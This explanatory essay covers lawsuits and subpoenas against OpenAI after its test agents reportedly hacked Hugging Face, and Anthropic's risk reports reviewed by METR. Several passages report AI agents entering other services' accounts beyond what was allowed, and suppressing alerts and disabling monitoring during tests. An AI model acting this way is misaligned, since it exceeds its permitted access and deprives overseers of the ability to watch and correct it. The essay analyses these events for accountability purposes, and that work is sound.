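In a letter dated August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 attorneys general from other states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident in case one of the states sued. They didn't ask OpenAI to hand over any records, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the letter as a demand for transparency. The eleven categories of records included OpenAI's internal reviews of the incident, its public statements about it, and any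 complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing.

The states drew partly on OpenAI's own announcement to write this list. For example, OpenAI had mentioned cases in which its models got into accounts on other services, and the attorneys general quoted its words when they told the company to keep everything about those cases.

They also asked OpenAI to stop running the kind of test that had gone wrong until it could show that it could run such tests safely. The request is understandable, but OpenAI uses these tests to measure how well its models can attack computers. A long halt would leave the company knowing less about its own models, whatever it publishes.

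State and federal officials then subpoenaed OpenAI for documents. Alabama announced its subpoena on August 24 in the Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served one as part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

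Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the FTC can act against companies that conceal known dangers or make inaccurate claims about their safeguards. Anthropic had itself reported that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during tests. It still received a subpoena, though it isn't clear whether the reports prompted the subpoena.

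On October 14, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Six of them had signed the August letter. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also cite what OpenAI had admitted about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

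### What the state took from OpenAI's reports

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and misled people about it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two recent OpenAI reports that Bonta cites. The table shows where the main allegations come from.

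| What the state alleges | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI noticed the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later | OpenAI's account of the incident |
| Agents working inside OpenAI suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring | A report OpenAI published in early October |
| Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | A research report OpenAI published about a month later |
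| OpenAI knew that AI could carry out cyberattacks | OpenAI's public warnings over nearly a decade |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | What OpenAI told the Attorney General's office |
| OpenAI misled the public about how it supervised tests | Its assurances of strict control and constant oversight |
| OpenAI misled the public about containment | Its assurances that its test environments were secure and its monitoring robust |

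The first four rows are based on material OpenAI published, and the last two on its promises. The state uses OpenAI's findings both to show that the company knew its models were dangerous and to argue that its promises were misleading, since a company whose agents can switch off its monitoring will struggle to defend a claim of constant oversight. If OpenAI had never made that claim, the October report would be much weaker evidence of deception.

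OpenAI gave the figure of 80 incidents to the Attorney General's office, which then put it in a public complaint. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta describing the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". A confidential report to a regulator can be expected to harm a company less than a public one only if the regulator keeps it confidential. An AI company has reason to be careful about what it tells an official who can sue it, much as pilots were with the agency that could suspend their licences.

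### Where SB 53 fits in

The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and its law on public nuisances. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. The title page doesn't cite SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over practices that break other laws. But the complaint's introduction is about misleading assurances and unsafe testing, and it doesn't mention SB 53 either.

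SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, which was disclosed in July. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047.

Other parts of SB 53 look more relevant. The law requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Critics had made a similar accusation within days of the announcement. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), several safety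 experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

Here too, unclear wording gave the company room to argue. One definition of "Critical" refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnson, conceded that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough to qualify. OpenAI has less room to argue about a different safeguard. In February, it argued that it didn't need protections against misalignment inside the company because the model in question hadn't shown long-range autonomy. Johnson pointed out that this argument is hard to repeat for models that reportedly operated on their own for days.

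Bonta may have had practical reasons to prefer the two older laws. SB 53 allows only limited fines, and its ban on misleading statements is narrow. Under the older laws, a judge can order a company to change how it operates. Boone reports that Bonta wants such an order and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices Bonta considers risky.

If that is why he chose these claims, AI companies can't reduce their legal risk just by having lawyers draft a cautious SB 53 framework. The Unfair Competition Law applies to what a company tells the public anywhere, including in a blog post that its lawyers didn't consider a safety document. The nuisance claim concerns what the company did, so it doesn't require a misleading statement.

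### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said since the incident OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. According to Boone, he listed detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

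The first part of the reply is at least partly right, since Anthropic had similar incidents. But it is a weak answer to the deception claim. If OpenAI told customers that it tested its models under constant oversight, Anthropic's incidents don't make that statement more accurate. They might even help the state argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

The two sides disagree more directly about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold some records, such as privilege or the risk of helping attackers.

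Both descriptions could be accurate. A company can publish long, frank reports on the incidents it chooses to discuss and still refuse to show investigators the rest. Readers then learn a lot about a few failures but, as with clinical trials before registries, can't tell whether those were typical of the 80.

### Publish less, or promise less?

A lab could conclude from the lawsuit that it should stop publishing awkward findings like those in the October report. The attorneys general's August letter had already quoted a news report that earlier tests turned up cases of disconnected monitoring systems, but the October report gave Bonta an admission from OpenAI itself. Without it, he might have had to rely on the press or on discovery. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, because lawmakers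 don't want to discourage repairs, but that protection usually doesn't cover a company's report on what went wrong.

OpenAI would not have hidden the attack by staying silent, though, because Hugging Face detected it, reported it to the FBI and published its own technical account. The states could also demand OpenAI's records, whether or not the company had written about them. If OpenAI had learned that its assurances about oversight were wrong and not corrected them, the accusation of deception would be stronger.

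A lab is more tempted to stay silent about a problem that nobody else has noticed. Merken and Scarcella found that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour in a test if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. Outsiders also can't learn about such findings unless the company discloses them.

The other lesson is to make fewer promises and publish more facts. If the invented AI company tells customers that it tests every model "under constant oversight", that claim becomes false the first time a test runs with nobody watching. A statement that staff reviewed the logs of 60% of last month's test runs would still be true after an accident. Readers would also learn more from it, including that nobody reviewed the other 40%.

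This would help the company against a claim of deception, but less against a claim of nuisance, since its own figure would show that it knew about the gap. Without a promise to review every run, outsiders would also lose a standard they can hold the company to. A company that only reports what it did last month can review fewer runs next month without breaking its word.

Another lawsuit suggests that giving up promises might not be enough to avoid being sued. On November 12, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings, which the groups say are "not wrong". It cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Dario Amodei's estimate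 of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly.

The groups also quote the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Anthropic had filed the latest version of the prospectus two days earlier. The warning may protect the company from shareholders who later say they weren't warned, but it gives other plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of the danger and carried on. A lawyer can't word it to avoid both risks. Still, campaigners can file a complaint without convincing a judge, and it would be a large step for a court to treat a general warning about a technology as proof that a company is breaking the law.

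### What the labs have published since August

So far there is little sign that OpenAI is publishing less. It released the October report on disabled monitoring two months after 15 states had told it to preserve its records, and the November report on supervision after eight states had sued. Its lawyers must have known that opponents would read both. The company had promised a technical report on the incident in July, so some of what it published fulfilled that promise. But no outsider could have forced it to disclose the finding about monitoring at that moment.

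It is harder to say whether OpenAI is making fewer promises. Its new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions is, if anything, another promise that a future plaintiff could compare with the facts. If the state's account is right, OpenAI has been most clearly reluctant in its dealings with investigators. It would then be following a different strategy from either of the two lessons, reporting candidly on subjects it has chosen while resisting handing over the underlying records.

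Anthropic also continued to disclose risks after the FTC's subpoena. Its November prospectus keeps the insurance warning and describes break-ins by its own models. But securities law punishes a company for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so this doesn't show what Anthropic would disclose voluntarily.

In the California lawsuit, no court has decided whether OpenAI misled anyone or created a nuisance, and by early December the company had had less than three weeks to react. It wrote the October and November reports before Bonta sued, so they can't show how the suit affected it. A few weeks of behaviour would prove little anyway, because the public wouldn't know if lawyers had quietly stopped a report. In its complaint, the state put the number of times OpenAI has lost control of its agents at 80. Outsiders can check next year whether the company publishes an updated figure.

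## Safety reports that outsiders check

If OpenAI publishes a new count of the times it lost control of its agents, readers will have to trust the number because they can't see the records behind it. Anthropic has shown some of its internal records to an outsider. Since 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks, often with access to the unredacted text. In one case, the public can therefore compare a company's published account with its internal one.

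### Risk reports under version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models the company has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. It must describe the dangers the company considered, its evidence about each model, and its safeguards, then say how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. It must also say where the company departed from the practices in its previous report. These requirements are much more demanding than the four summaries SB 53 requires, but Anthropic wrote them for itself and can change them.

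Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The full text then goes to the board, to the trustees who elect most of the board, and to all staff with regular clearance. An engineer who knows that a test went badly can check how the report describes it and complain anonymously. By contrast, few of the engineers at the Nimrod's base knew that their aircraft had a safety case.

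The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic says it will keep redactions to a minimum and gives four grounds for them: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, and intellectual property includes "confidential business information", which could cover most of what an AI company knows.

An outside reviewer receives a nearly unredacted report and has 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. But version 3.0 requires this review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", so a heavily redacted report on less capable models doesn't need it. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Redactions are significant if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic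 decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or trustees decide whether the redactions are significant.

Williams and Freund object in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and calls its approach an experiment.

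### The pressure to find nothing

Earlier versions of the policy could oblige Anthropic to pause if a model reached a danger threshold. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, admitted to this pressure but didn't think it had caused any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky's account carries some weight because he volunteered the embarrassing part of it. But he was judging his own colleagues, and pressure can distort a company's conclusions without making any single decision look unreasonable. Suppose five test results each have two reasonable readings, and staff choose the convenient one every time. Random choices would produce that pattern only 1 time in 32, but someone would have to look at all five results to notice it.

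Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a bad test result would now have less serious consequences for the company. In the earlier worked example, a company in that position has less reason to avoid a test. The change also removed a safeguard for the public. Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't have kept.

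### METR's early reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on October 28, 2025, before version 3.0 existed. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw all the text redacted from the public version, and Anthropic asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers of the public version at least knew that a critical outsider had read the missing passages. But METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

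In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with unredacted access, and found the evidence generally clear.

METR's next review was much harsher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few participants, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

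METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The company reached what seems to be the right conclusion with an inadequate argument. An outside reader could have criticised the small sample, but would have had trouble discovering the miscounted answer.

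The miscount favoured the company's conclusion, which fits with staff being under pressure to find no danger. But it involved only one answer, and carelessness would explain it just as well. Whatever the cause, Anthropic learned how to run a better survey, because METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. METR also expected the company to correct the public report. It published a second review to cover the changes but told readers to rely on the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it, so the mistakes stayed on record despite the corrections.

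METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows what a review of redactions can miss. Anthropic hadn't asked for comments on any specific redactions in this section, but the section's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which Anthropic hadn't published. METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave this material out. When Anthropic removed a whole appendix from the same report, it left an entry in the table of contents, so readers knew that something was missing, but they get no such sign when a company only summarises its evidence.

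On October 20, METR published a review of another risk report, from August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work relatively lightweight because they had seen only the internal report, not the data behind it. The argument in that report was fairly detailed. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight numbered claims in the case on misalignment, followed by the limitations, so a critic can say which claim fails.

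Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company read them. But if Anthropic had vetoed a review, the public might never have known that it existed. Reviews published under such terms could give too favourable a picture, as published drug trials did before trial registries.

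### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. The aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. METR's main project had already started on August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it lasted until October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

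To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR still had less access than an employee in some respects. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

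METR's main conclusion, published on November 5, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

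Under the terms of the project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a disclosure. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

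The public still learned a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' scores rule that out. Anthropic had already estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in one system card, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

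Outsiders could also build on the published figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version. The estimate has three steps:

- Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If methods alone cause overall progress to double, they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
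- Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
- Easy discoveries run out sooner when research is faster, which pushes the figure up to about ten.

Cotra stresses that this is uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Readers who doubt the result can replace any of the assumptions with their own, but they can't examine METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI because Anthropic redacted them.

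It is less clear what Anthropic itself learned. The data came from Anthropic, and METR found that the company's researchers were as unsure as its own about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A second opinion on ambiguous data can be valuable, but nothing published so far shows that METR's changed anyone's mind at Anthropic.

### One estimate, two versions

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about this subject in its August risk report. The report's public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we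 do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Brinsa also reports that METR used the private figures to calculate one early indicator and got 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" was a more informative description than "less than two", and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic could defend its sentence, since 1.97 is less than two and its best guess was lower still. But readers most needed to know that the true figure might already have passed two, because the most important number under Anthropic's own policy was close to that. By July 2026 the company had redefined its threshold for AI research. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)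 agrees that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders usually have to guess at such differences between a public text and a private one. In this case, the company included the uncertainty in an internal report that staff could read, but gave the public a firmer statement than its own analysis supported. A regulator who only checked that the report existed, or who judged only the public text, would have noticed nothing wrong.

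### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic made a similar change to the wording of its share prospectus. In early November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. In the amended version of November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

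The policy allows this, because an expectation is enough. Acting on an expectation is also more cautious, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in practice, and the wording let Anthropic accept the threshold without conceding that. An outsider with access can repeat the measurement of an observed speed-up, but to check an expectation they would need to see the forecast behind it, which Anthropic hasn't published.

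On Karnofsky's account, Anthropic may have made the admission because crossing the threshold no longer threatened it with a pause, so it had less to lose by being candid. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold meant ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, and risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. But METR had published its estimate five days earlier, which made a denial harder to sustain, and securities law punishes companies that leave important facts out of a prospectus. All three factors probably encouraged the admission, so the episode can't show that milder consequences for crossing a threshold are enough to make companies more honest.

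### What regulators will see

Anthropic chose its reviewer and agreed on the terms. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can check a company's safety work without an invitation. The Act's Code of Practice sets out one way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. In the report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risks, describe what would make that justification fail, and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from testing. In most cases, it must also bring in independent evaluators.

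The AI Office can therefore judge whether the report is adequate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand more information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This comes closer to external verification than anything in SB 53. Companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these help others assess or reduce the risks, so the public sees much less than the AI Office does. If a company sent the AI Office a document as weak as the February survey analysis, the public might never find out.

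Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's risk reports contain roughly what companies already have to tell the AI Office and, in quarterly summaries, the state of California. If so, much of the analysis would exist even if the reports weren't published, and the main benefit of publishing them is that the public can learn from them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is closer to the Californian law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and the first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The biggest difference is that a company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A report written in three days will have more gaps than one written in two weeks, but lawyers will have had less time to soften its wording. The deadline does little about incidents that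 a company fails to notice, as when OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's computers for days before OpenAI heard about it.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. An auditor with access to the survey forms would probably have caught the missing answer that Anthropic counted as negative. But by 2028, the models Anthropic described in August 2026 will be long out of date. Even METR's review, which took about three months to appear, was slow for a company whose models improve this quickly.

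### Private candour and public evidence

Both the European system and Anthropic's are based on the idea that a company will tell a trusted reader more than it will tell the public. METR's experience supports this. Anthropic would probably not hand over training data and forecasts for its unreleased models without a right to redact them.

The redactions also had a better justification than avoiding embarrassment. If METR had explained in detail how Anthropic made its research twice as fast, competitors could have copied the methods, and the race that worries METR would have sped up. But the same evidence would help governments decide whether to slow the race. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators could then see the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals, if they kept it confidential. They might not, since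 California included in a public complaint the figure of 80 incidents that OpenAI had given to the state's Attorney General.

Cotra argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published documents. Scientists outside the industry would gain less from faster progress than its employees would, so they might balance speed and safety differently. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company can easily hire a friendly one.

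The last argument applies to METR's own report. Readers know how METR handled the public index and can see that it reported the unhelpful figure of 1.4. But they have to rely on METR's reputation when judging the evidence it considered strongest.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and what the reviewer checks against

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Under version 3.0, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR easily meets the financial rule but has more trouble with the one on dependence, because reviewers can't do this work unless the companies give them access.

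So far METR has reviewed Anthropic independently, telling the public that one of the company's arguments was inadequate and that another public statement was too reassuring. But a company that disliked such reviews could invite someone else next time. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that these fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Neither company has to offer the same access again.

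Someone other than management could order the review. Anthropic's trustees can now demand an outside audit of a risk report, but they had not asked for one by the time The Next Web examined the August report.

Even a fully independent auditor needs a standard to audit against, and in most cases the company has written it. Before the August report came out, Anthropic changed its policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the people making them to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such people significant help but said they didn't meet the new threshold. An auditor who checked the models against the current policy could find that the company had complied, but to test the company's judgement, the auditor would also have to ask whether the threshold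 should have changed.

The same problem could weaken the Illinois audits. If an auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a promise to "carry out further assessment where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes an annual outside review of this limited kind, which will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

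Cotra thinks verification is the wrong priority for now, because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. In her view, outsiders should investigate open questions and produce new evidence, much as scientists do. METR took this approach in its November project. It studied how fast Anthropic was moving before it considered whether the August report was right, and what it found about speed exposed the report's weakness. An auditor who had started with the sentence "not yet by a factor of 2" could have confirmed it from Anthropic's central estimate without finding that weakness.
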